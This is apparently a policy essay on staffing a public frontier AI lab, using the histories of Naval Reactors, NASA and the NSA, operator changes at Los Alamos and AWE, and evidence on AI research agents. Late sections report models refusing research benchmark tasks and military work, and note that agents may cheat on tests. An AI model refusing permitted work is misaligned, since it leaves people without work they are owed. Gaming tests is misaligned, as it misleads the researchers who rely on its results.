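The National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958, which created NASA, let the agency fill up to 260 scientific, engineering and administrative posts without following the ordinary civil-service rules. NASA could pay up to $19,000 a year for these posts, or $21,000 for ten of them. These limits were 9% and 20% above the top of the ordinary scale, which was $17,500. NASA could also start engineers and scientists new to government up to two grades above the normal level. These exceptions helped it fill senior posts, but they were smaller than those available today, when the standard maximum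 for critical position pay is 28% above the ordinary federal limit.

### What NASA did itself, and what companies built

President Kennedy committed the country to a moon landing in May 1961, and NASA grew very fast. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, part of a history of the programme, gives these totals:

| Workforce | 1960 | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| NASA civil servants | 10,000 | 36,000 (1966) |
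| Contractors' employees | 36,500 | 376,700 (1965) |
| Contractor staff for each civil servant | about 4 | about 10 |

NASA's own engineers chose the overall plan for reaching the Moon, set the requirements for the spacecraft and rockets, tested equipment and ran the flights. Von Braun's centre in Huntsville could also build large rockets, and it made the first stages for the first two Saturn V flights. Boeing made those for the later flights. Companies built most of the rest, including IBM, which supplied the instruments that guided the Saturn. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* counts more than 250 subcontractors on the rocket, which cost $9.3 billion to develop.

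In a 1962 report to President Kennedy, a group led by his budget director, David Bell, warned that this heavy contracting could leave the government without enough skilled people to supervise research. The group recommended better pay and more interesting technical work inside government. Sitaraman and Pascal made much the same argument about AI in 2024.

Apollo is therefore a poor example of a government doing without companies. But contractors supplied less of the scarce expertise than the ten-to-one ratio suggests, because many of their employees made parts. A government AI lab that bought its chips and buildings from companies would be in a similar position. It would be more dependent if it had to ask OpenAI or Anthropic which model design to use, or could not tell whether a training run was going badly.

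NASA's retention is hard to judge from the totals, which count posts and not how long people stayed. Chamberlin and Owen Maynard, another leading engineer from Avro, both stayed for more than a decade before leaving for American companies in 1970, the year after the first moon landing. An AI lab would do very well to keep its best researchers that long, since they would have offers from rivals the whole time.

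### The NSA's mathematicians

The US Army trained its own codebreakers long before the NSA opened in 1952. In 1930 the army's chief codebreaker, William Friedman, hired three young mathematicians, Frank Rowlett, Abraham Sinkov and Solomon Kullback, at $2,000 a year. None of them had professional experience with codes, and Friedman taught them himself. In 1940 Rowlett led the team that worked out how Purple, Japan's main diplomatic cipher machine, operated. All three later held senior posts at the NSA.

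The team solved Purple ten years after its first lessons, though it had solved an earlier Japanese machine in the mid-1930s. The NSA still hires mathematicians who know nothing about secret codebreaking and trains them through classes and a series of jobs in different offices, typically over about three years. It has little choice, because people cannot learn most of this work at a university.

The NSA had more trouble hiring leading mathematicians, who usually preferred to stay at universities, and one solution was to borrow them for the summer. A 1952 symposium included A. Adrian Albert and Andrew Gleason, who were among the best-known American algebraists and analysts of the time. In a letter to the Secretary of Commerce, the agency's director described a plan to hire about fifteen scientists for two months, on temporary appointments outside the normal rules (NSA, 1953). He wrote that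 he would be handicapped in his mission without answers to the problems they were to study. Two months might be long enough for a mathematician to have a useful idea, but it would hardly be long enough for an engineer to build a frontier model.

In 1958 a panel of scientists led by William Baker, head of research at Bell Laboratories, looked for a more permanent solution. The panel grew out of a discussion among Eisenhower's advisers on foreign intelligence, according to Killian, then the president's science adviser, in *About NSA*. It concluded that the NSA could not attract enough of the leading mathematicians and recommended an institute outside the agency.

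The result was a research centre in Princeton, New Jersey, run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that several universities had formed to advise the military. Princeton University put up a building for the centre in 1960. Many of its mathematicians were university faculty, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, and a dozen major universities sponsored the institute by the early 1960s. Faculty could work on the NSA's problems without becoming civil servants or leaving academic life permanently. The institute could also pay more than the federal scale. Congress had let the NSA hire outside ordinary civil-service rules in 1959 but kept its salaries tied to that scale.

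The centre attracted very good mathematicians. In the 1960s Leonard Baum and Lloyd Welch developed a method there for finding hidden patterns in sequences of data, which engineers later used in speech recognition. James Simons, already a respected geometer, joined in 1964. The institute dismissed him in 1968 after he publicly opposed the Vietnam War, and he later founded Renaissance Technologies, one of the most profitable hedge funds in history. Students protested against the centre, and it eventually moved off campus. A university-run AI lab could also lose staff if its sponsor expected them to keep quiet about how the government used their work.

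This is the closest of the three precedents for a government that wants to avoid an operator contract with an incumbent. The NSA could not hire enough of the people it wanted, so it turned to a non-profit next door to a university. The centre still exists, as an FFRDC. But the mathematicians, like Oppenheimer's physicists, were already at universities, so the institute only had to offer them work that was better than an academic job or compatible with one. An AI institute that borrowed its experts from companies, as the centre borrowed professors, would fail the test of *no borrowed staff*.

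### How these timetables compare with AI

The table puts the three programmes side by side.

| Programme | Experts at the start | Training and time | Pay | Who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | A few officers, with help from Oak Ridge | 12–18 months for a new engineer by 1980; seven years to the first working reactor | Industry often paid double | A long-serving core, but many left after a few years |
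| NASA | About 8,000 from NACA and over 4,000 from the army | Mostly on the job; under four years to the first American in orbit | Up to 20% above the ordinary scale for special posts | Some leading engineers stayed until after the moon landing |
| NSA and the Princeton centre | Wartime codebreakers and university mathematicians | About three years for a new mathematician at the NSA today | Federal scale at the NSA; more freedom at Princeton | Career staff at the NSA; many visiting academics at Princeton |

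All three began with people who already knew part of the work, and had newcomers work beside them. Their funding also lasted long enough for them to benefit from the training. Rickover's school would have been a poor investment if Congress had cancelled the nuclear submarine in 1951, just as its first students graduated. Special pay helped, but it was modest everywhere except perhaps at Princeton.

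The main difficulty is setting up the training system, which takes longer than training one person. Someone with a good degree in physics or computer science could probably become useful at an AI lab within a year, as many recent recruits at Anthropic must have done. But Rickover's office opened in the summer of 1948, and the first Oak Ridge class did not finish until the spring of 1951. A government that began in January 2027 on the same timetable would get its first graduates in the second half of 2029. By comparison, DeepSeek took 17 months to release a competitive model, and Moonshot took 28.

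Knowledge of AI would also go out of date much faster than knowledge of reactors. Pressurised-water reactors, like the one in the Nautilus, have powered American submarines ever since, so an engineer who learned the principles in 1955 could use them for a whole career. An AI course written in 2023 would have included little on training models to reason by reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek described publicly in January 2025. The teachers would have to keep building models themselves to know what to teach.

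A public AI lab could also start work before it had a school. Rickover's office was already directing research at the laboratories while its engineers were studying. The AI lab could hire a few dozen experienced people, have them train medium-sized models in the first year, and assign several newcomers to each team. At first, it would rely heavily on former employees of the existing companies. If enough of the newcomers stayed, it could later rely on those former employees much less. Naval Reactors had made a similar shift by the 1960s.

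Naval Reactors and NASA both relied on companies, but their contractors were in a weaker position than Anthropic or OpenAI would be. In 1948 neither Westinghouse nor General Electric had built a submarine reactor, and both needed the government's uranium, laboratories and money to learn how. NASA's contractors had no private customers for a moon rocket. An AI company that ran a government lab would already know more than the officials supervising it, and would have a profitable business of its own to protect.

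## Would hiring the companies as operators solve the problem?

A government might accept a contractor that knows more than its supervisors if the contract brought in a team that can build frontier models. But the operators of public laboratories usually bring very few people with them, and most of the staff stay when the operator changes. This is convenient for an existing laboratory but would be little help to a new one, which has no staff to keep.

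### What an operator brings

The contractor at a laboratory such as Los Alamos supplies the director and other senior managers, along with systems for managing staff, money and projects. It also employs the staff, and does not have to follow civil-service rules. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) explains that the government chooses operators partly for the expertise it expects from their parent organisations. A university may attract better researchers, while a company may be better at managing budgets and large projects.

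An operator has less freedom than this suggests. The Energy Department stations its own employees at each of its FFRDCs to supervise daily operations. Gallo cites a 2013 report in which three think tanks complained that these officials double-check decisions that research teams and managers should make themselves. AI researchers who are used to changing an experiment the same day might mind such supervision more than lower pay.

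### Los Alamos changed operators twice

The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 until the end of May 2006. After a series of security and management failures, the Energy Department opened the contract to competition. The winner was Los Alamos National Security, a new company in which the university was one of four partners. According to Physics Today's *LANL has new boss* (2006), another partner, the engineering firm Bechtel, would handle daily management and the university would run the science.

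The company chose 20 people to lead the laboratory, 16 of them from outside, according to Daily Bruin (2006), a University of California student newspaper. Its contract required it to hire all the other staff, except certain senior managers, and to give them pay and benefits "substantially equivalent" to what they already had, according to the NNSA, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Daily Bruin also reported that two weeks before the handover, the laboratory's director told the university's regents that 9,100 of the 9,500 employees, or 96%, had signed their new contracts.

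Some staff left later. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Contract Transition Activities at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2007) found that the change would add about $176 million to the laboratory's costs, through higher salaries and retirement contributions, larger fees and state taxes. The department and the company planned to absorb this partly by letting staff leave voluntarily. Physics Today's *450 LANL employees apply to voluntarily leave* (2007) reported that about 450 people, about 5% of the workforce, applied to leave in December 2007, after the laboratory invited applications because it was short of money.

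The Energy Department replaced this operator too, after safety and security lapses. Triad National Security took over in November 2018. It was led by the University of California, Texas A&M University and Battelle, a non-profit that manages several laboratories. Triad also had to hire the existing staff. Five weeks before the handover, its chief executive, Thomas Mason, said that Triad had sent out 10,200 job offers and that he did not expect many people to leave (Leone 2018, *Triad Still on Track to Take Over Los Alamos on Nov. 1*). His statement is weaker evidence than the 2006 count because it was a forecast by the person in charge. Some executives also came from the old operator, including Michael Bernardin, who went from running weapons physics to running weapons design (Leone 2018, *Triad Identifies 11 More Future Los Alamos Execs*).

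Neither change was a complete break, since the University of California was a partner every time.

### Britain bought the operator's company

The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, went from private to public management in 2021. A group formed by Jacobs, Lockheed Martin and Serco had managed AWE plc, the company that employed the staff, and held its shares, according to ExchangeMonitor's *UK Nuclear Complex Management Renationalized* (2021). The Ministry of Defence took over the shares when it ended the group's contract on 30 June 2021, so the staff kept the same employer. They also kept the same terms and conditions, according to the UK government's *AWE PLC* (2021). The ministry brought in a new chair and several new directors but kept the chief executive.

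AWE's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2023) shows no exodus of staff. The workforce was 5,932 full-time equivalents at the end of 2020 and 6,025 in March 2022, nine months after the takeover. The company still had to replace the 8.19% of its staff, roughly 490 people, who left in the year to March 2022. The departure rate had fallen during the first year of the pandemic and began rising in April 2021, three months before the takeover, so some of the rise may have had nothing to do with the new owner. Civil Service World's *Atomic Weapons Establishment transfer to public ownership dubbed ‘complete shambles’* (2021) does report that a trade union complained about how officials had handled the change.

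| Change of operator | Staff beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 2006 | 9,500 | 9,100 (96%) had signed new contracts two weeks before the change |
| Los Alamos, 2018 | 10,200 received offers | New director expected few to leave |
| AWE, 2021 | 5,932 | 6,025 nine months after the change; 8.2% left in the year to March 2022 |

AWE also kept much of its freedom over pay. The Treasury and the Cabinet Office agreed to leave it outside the usual guidance on civil-service pay because it competes with industry for scarce skills, though they must still approve its overall pay framework. A government therefore does not need a private operator to keep a laboratory's staff off civil-service pay, because it can exempt an employer that it owns outright.

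### A new lab has no staff to inherit

The staff at Los Alamos and AWE had good reasons to stay. They kept the same jobs at similar pay, and a weapons designer has very few other places to work. The change of operator at Los Alamos in 2006 brought in about 20 people at the top of an organisation of 9,500. If the government hired OpenAI on the same terms to run a new AI lab, it would get some experienced managers. OpenAI would have to find everyone else by transferring its own researchers or recruiting on the open market, where any other operator could recruit too.

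Transferred researchers might leave if the government later changed operators. Leone reports that in 2018 some Los Alamos managers who were permanent employees of the old operator's parent companies went back to them. If Anthropic staffed a lab from its own ranks, most of the important researchers might be able to go back in the same way. The government could reduce the risk by making the operator employ everyone through a separate company that the state could later buy, as Britain bought AWE plc. But researchers might refuse to move to such a company if it meant giving up unvested Anthropic stock.

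### What a company has besides its people

An incumbent could bring a team that already works together, along with the code, data and models the team uses. jhallard lists what a government might try to transfer from one AI company to another, including datasets, methods of generating artificial training data, training routines, evaluation software and details of a model's design. These would save a new lab a lot of time. For example, a team with an incumbent's training code would not have to work out how to restart a run after thousands of chips fail.

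However, such material is harder to move than chips. jhallard points out that any competent lab can use new processors at once, while an improvement that depends on one model's design may not work in another. The code would be most useful to the people who wrote it, on the kind of cluster they wrote it for. Some of the data would also lose value as the incumbent collected more from its users.

The government could get most of these things without making the company an operator. It could license code or a model and pay for engineers to explain them. A management contract might add an intact team under its own managers. But the company would have to leave part of its team behind to run its own business, and only citizens could get clearances for secret work.

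### Would the company's researchers come?

Unlike those who resigned to join a public lab, researchers on assignment could keep their salaries, and their stock would continue to vest. This matters most for Anthropic's many recent recruits.

The company would have less reason to agree. Under contracts like Triad's at Los Alamos, the government reimburses the operator's allowable costs and pays a fee. Leone puts Triad's maximum fee at $50 million a year, or 2% of a contract that the Department of Energy values at about $2.5 billion a year. If Anthropic supplied 300 people at its average cost per person, the ceiling on contractor pay would leave it $176 million a year short, more than three times Triad's maximum fee. The agency would have to grant exceptions to the ceiling for hundreds of people or pay an unusually large fee.

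Anthropic would also lose the commercial work of the people it sent. EconoTimes put its revenue per employee above $6.6 million, which comes to about $2 billion for 300 people. The company would not lose all of that revenue, but it would think carefully about whom to send. It might still accept the contract to gain political influence or to use the government's chips and scientific data. Even so, the lab could be a low priority for the company, as Rickover's work was at General Electric.

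The researchers would have to agree as well. jhallard uses a thought experiment about the Pentagon and Anthropic to explore what could happen without the researchers' consent. The events are imaginary, though jhallard thinks the mechanisms are real. The Pentagon first demands an existing model without Anthropic's restrictions, and then the newest one, which refuses some military tasks because of how the company trained it. After a court battle, the government forces Anthropic to train a version that does not refuse them.

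The employees deliver the government's work, but take twice as long as usual. They work fewer late nights, communicate more formally and document decisions to protect themselves. Then three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers who can afford to give up their stock. Managers reorganise the teams and new people learn to run fragile systems, which slows even the work the government had not interfered with. Investors lose confidence, so the government props up the company in return for more control. Eventually the employees who came for the money leave too, and the government controls a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

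A voluntary contract would avoid much of this. The company could ask for volunteers and keep the rest of its staff on commercial work, and investors might welcome the new revenue. But the first part of the scenario could still happen, because a chief executive can sign a contract that the researchers dislike. Google had accepted Project Maven voluntarily when thousands of its employees objected. A voluntary agreement can also lead to a dispute over terms. Anthropic was already supplying the Pentagon when the two clashed over how the military could use Claude.

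The scenario is an insider's informed guess, and it does not measure how much people slow down or how many leave. The Los Alamos figures suggest that a new employer alone does not drive people away, but the staff there went on doing the work they had chosen. Researchers who joined Anthropic to build a commercial assistant or study its safety might react very differently if assigned to build military AI. A contract that specified the lab's purpose and how the government could use its models would give the company a better chance of finding volunteers.

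### Universities, Battelle, MITRE and new non-profits

The alternatives to an existing AI company include organizations that already run public laboratories. Battelle helps manage Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. The California Institute of Technology runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which has built several Mars rovers. MITRE, a non-profit, operates research centers for the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. None of them has built a frontier model or could bring a team that has. But the University of California had never designed a bomb when it began operating Los Alamos, and Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, did the recruiting. An AI lab under one of these operators would depend heavily on finding a research director whom other good researchers wanted to work for.

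A new non-profit could start with such a director and design its pay and rules for AI researchers. It would also need accountants, security staff and a record of managing public money, all of which Battelle already has. The non-profit and Battelle could share a contract, much as universities and companies have done at Los Alamos.

The options depend on which agency sponsors the lab. Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Pentagon from establishing new FFRDCs, and it caps the staff time the Pentagon can use at existing ones, according to Gallo. The Pentagon could instead sponsor a university-affiliated research center, which is a similar arrangement inside a university. It already has 15 of these centers. The Energy and Commerce Departments do not face the ban on new FFRDCs.

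The most detailed American proposal for a new center is the National AI Laboratory, which the Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor. The federation argues that an FFRDC could attract staff with higher pay than the civil service, important research problems and the freedom to publish, without serving a company's commercial interests. It suggests that one of the many universities and non-profits with relevant expertise could run the lab, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could supply the officials who judge the lab's work.

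The federation describes a pilot with dozens of researchers and support staff, which would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has a staff of about 700 and a budget less than 15% of the lowest estimate for renting 50,000 chips for a year. The laboratory would mainly test models that others had trained, develop standards and advise on export controls. It might train small models for experiments, but the federation considers building industry-sized ones an avoidable expense. If its recruiting plan worked, that would be good evidence that a non-profit could hire evaluators and safety researchers, but weaker evidence that it could hire people who can lead a frontier training run.

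The federation estimates that setting it up would take 12 to 18 months from the first public notice to full operation, based partly on two centers that MITRE runs. For one of them, the cybersecurity center, 17 months passed between the notice in April 2013 and the contract in September 2014. DeepSeek took the same amount of time to go from its founding to a competitive model. To move faster, the government could add an AI lab to an existing Energy Department laboratory, which already has an operator, though the government would still have to recruit the researchers.

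### Combining public management with company help

A university or non-profit could manage the lab and borrow a few dozen company researchers for a year or two. The permanent staff would work beside them and gradually take over. Lockwood, in notes on government and AI, recommends sabbaticals and joint appointments. He also suggests that laboratories plan for constant turnover, as they already do with the young researchers who help prepare software for new supercomputers. Borrowed researchers could fit this plan if their terms did not all end together. The company could still call them back in the middle of a training run, so the contract would need to set a minimum stay.

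The lab could also license a company's model and adapt it. It would have a strong model within weeks and could concentrate on post-training, security and secret uses. But its staff would learn little about pre-training. Holding the model's parameters would protect the lab in a dispute with the supplier, but the lab would need a new agreement to get the next version.

A lab could do both, using the licensed model for urgent work while its own staff and the borrowed researchers trained medium-sized models from scratch. This would cost more than either arrangement alone, but the government would have a useful model while its team learned.

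In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a much larger partnership, in which the United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training runs together at secure sites. It would start with a pilot project, expand if the pilot succeeded, and later absorb the remaining projects. Belfield argues for it mainly on grounds of safety, security and legitimacy, and expects frontier training to become too expensive for almost any company. Anthropic's large commitments to buy computing suggest that companies can raise more than Belfield assumed. The pilot is the most useful part for staffing, because the government could see whether company researchers would join before committing to the full partnership. If the partnership absorbed its rivals, researchers who disliked it would have few comparable jobs in the allied countries.

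The table shows which of the four readings of "without the incumbents" each arrangement satisfies.

| Arrangement | No operator contract | No borrowed staff | No former employees | No company models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent as operator | Fails | Fails | Fails | Almost certainly fails |
| University or non-profit with its own recruits | Passes | Passes | Fails if it hires from incumbents | Depends on its tools |
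| Non-profit with borrowed company researchers | Passes | Fails | Fails | Depends on its tools |
| Non-profit with an incumbent's licensed model | Passes | Passes, unless the supplier sends engineers | Depends on whom it hires | Fails |
| Non-profit with both | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| National AI Laboratory | Passes | Passes, if it hires its own staff | Probably fails | Fails, since it has to study them |
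| Belfield's partnership | Depends on who manages it | Fails if companies lend staff | Almost certainly fails | Probably fails |

A company that lent researchers or licensed models to the lab would be helping a possible competitor. It would probably ask for limits on what the lab could sell or publish, and might keep its newest methods back. FFRDC status would reassure the company somewhat, because a center may not use its special access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts, as Gallo notes. That rule would not stop the lab from giving agencies a free model that they would otherwise have bought from the company, so the two sides would have to settle that in the licence.

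## Does AI that does research reduce the staff needed?

A lab that licensed a strong model could also use it in its own research, as the existing AI companies already do with theirs. If AI agents could do most of the work of building a frontier model, a government would need to recruit far fewer people, but it would then depend on whoever supplied the agents.

### Coding, running and choosing experiments

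Suppose a team wants to know whether extra mathematics in the training data makes a model better at physics. Someone has to write code to build the new data mixture, train several small models, restart any runs that crash and compare the scores. Then someone has to decide what to try next.

Agents can already do much of the work of coding and running experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model gets a published paper's code and data and must rerun everything to confirm the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

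Faster coding increases research output only to a limited extent if people still do everything else. Thomas Kwa makes this argument about Anthropic's researchers, although some colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disagree. If a researcher spends half the week on code and the other half on choosing experiments and interpreting them, an agent that writes code instantly can at most double that researcher's output. On the same assumption, a lab that needed 300 technical staff could manage with 150. But those 150 would all be choosing and interpreting experiments, and people who are good at that are harder to recruit than programmers.

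### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that agents speed up frontier research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

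Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, for the estimate, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from mid-August to late October and held about fifteen interviews. On their main measure, an index that combines the results of many tests, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

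METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is more confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers, which would include a public lab.

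The estimate is about speed, so a government cannot use it to work out how many people Anthropic could do without. The company has more than five times as many employees as at the end of 2024, so agents have not stopped it from hiring. METR gave no separate figures for each stage of training. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life".

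Faster progress also makes it harder to catch up with the leading labs. If they are moving twice as fast, a lab that stays six months behind lacks what used to be a year's progress. A public lab might therefore need good agents to avoid falling further behind before it could use them to reduce its staff.

### TasteVal: models against 24 experts

Choosing experiments well is part of what researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared the taste of models and human experts on eight new research tasks, on topics such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested described each experiment in words. A separate agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, so programming skill gave no advantage.

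Each attempt could use 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two of them tried each task with the same coding agent, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

The main score, the compute multiplier, is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the chip time the model needed. A model that uses 10 hours of chip time to match what the expert achieved in 20 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, though with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

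Opus 5.5 was much faster than the experts, but its final improvement over a deliberately naive solution was only 14% larger than theirs. Models have taken more than 14 months to double their scores on that measure. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the AI submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions had no such component either, so the tasks may have rewarded careful use of known methods.

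The experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Models also had an easier job than most frontier researchers, who have to invent their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

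### Directing a whole training programme

A research director has to decide which problems matter, divide thousands of chips among teams, and judge whether to stop a run that has already cost $100 million. METR did not measure whether AI could do this work at Anthropic. TasteVal gave each model a single chip and a problem that someone else had chosen.

Two other tests come a little closer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published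 in 2026. The models did well on broad directions but much worse on specific approaches.

Both tests score a model on how well it agrees with people, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would lower its score. Their results are still a reason to doubt that a lab could open in 2027 with AI agents in place of a research director.

### Would the remaining researchers have more power?

jhallard argues that automation may erode the power that researchers' scarcity now gives them to resist a government. AI agents would take over support, operations and finance work first, and then software engineering. Power inside the company would pass to a small group of executives, whom governments know how to pressure through board seats, regulation and personal liability. A government that waited could therefore gain control of a company without driving away the people who made it valuable.

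jhallard also describes a less convenient possibility. Perhaps "the last 50 people in the building" have judgement that nobody can replicate, and they keep enormous power however much of the other work agents do. jhallard does not know which is more likely, and thinks nobody inside the labs does either.

A public lab could afford to pay 50 people $4 million a year each. The total of $200 million is slightly less than 300 people would cost at the contractor pay ceiling. The agency would need exceptions to the ceiling for all 50. The AI companies could also afford to bid more for them, and losing five people from a team of 50 could stop a project.

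### Whose agents would the lab use?

The existing AI companies own the best research agents. A public lab that used Claude in place of 200 engineers would need fewer former Anthropic employees, but it would depend on Anthropic's product and so fail the test of *no company models*. Anthropic could cut off access, as it did to xAI, or enforce its limits on using Claude to build competing models.

An agent may also refuse the work. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn left out an earlier model, Fable 5.0, because it refused so often. A lab that studied weapons or cyberattacks would probably get more refusals than they did.

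The existing AI companies don't release their best models, even to paying customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Peter Wildeford's remark that AI companies also run their models with perhaps 10,000 times as much computing as ordinary users can. That number is a loose guess. A government lab with its own large cluster could close some of the gap, but only if the company supplying the model let it run many copies.

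A government licence that included the model's parameters would protect the lab's access. If it also covered an unreleased model, the lab might start level with its supplier. But jhallard expects a model obtained this way to fall behind other closed models within three months, and perhaps behind free ones within a year.

Extra computing can offset some of that ageing. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its multiplier rose to about 2.1, close to the 2.3 of the newer Opus 5.5, but it cost 42% more to run than Opus 5.5.

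Open-weight models would give a lab the most independence, but they are weaker at research. TasteVal included GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, from Zhipu and Moonshot, two companies that often publish their models' weights. GLM scored 0.59 and Kimi 0.45, so GLM would need roughly four times as much experimental computing as Opus 5.5, and Kimi roughly five times as much. If multipliers double every three months, they are six or seven months behind Opus 5.5. The confidence intervals are wide, and TasteVal did not test Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may be closer.

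| Source of agents | Capability gap in late 2026 | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription to a public company model | No gap with other customers; an unknown gap with the company's own researchers | The company changes the model, restricts its use or ends access |
| Government licence with the parameters | Little or none if it covers an unreleased model; otherwise the same as a subscription | The model ages within months unless the licence covers its successors |
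| Open-weight model | About six or seven months behind the best public model on TasteVal | The government bars Chinese models from secret work |

A lab could use a company's agents for everyday coding and keep an open-weight model ready in case it lost access. A dispute with the supplier would then slow the lab down without forcing it to stop.

### Who would still be hard to find

Agents would save a public lab the most staff in data engineering, programming and routine testing. But these are mostly jobs that a government could fill anyway, as the US Tech Force has shown for software and data. The lab would still need people who have led a very large pre-training or reinforcement-learning run, and would struggle to find them, since nobody has shown that agents can lead one alone. It would also need researchers who can tell when an agent has mistaken a lucky result for progress or found a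 way to cheat on a test. Alignment researchers might become more important, because the lab would be trusting agents with more of its work.

Training new leaders could also become harder. Newcomers have usually learned by doing routine work beside experienced people, and agents would do much of that work. A lab that expected to rely less over time on former employees of the existing AI companies would have to give junior staff their own experiments, even when an agent could run them more cheaply.

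How long these people will stay scarce is uncertain. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on an expert workshop in July 2025, describes some observers who expected AI research to be fully automated and others who saw AI as only a better software tool. Events since then favour the first group. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Mowshowitz quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Todd is extending a recent trend, and progress could slow if choosing problems proves harder to automate than running experiments.

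A lab that hired its first staff in early 2027 would still need a few dozen experienced people, though probably fewer engineers than DeepSeek needed for V3. If the government instead took 12 to 18 months to set up a new centre, the lab would open in 2028. On Todd's projection, the existing companies would need few human researchers by then, and students from a school on Rickover's timetable would not graduate until more than a year after that. The lab might have little trouble finding people, since the companies would need fewer of them, but it would have much more trouble getting agents as good as the ones the companies kept for themselves.
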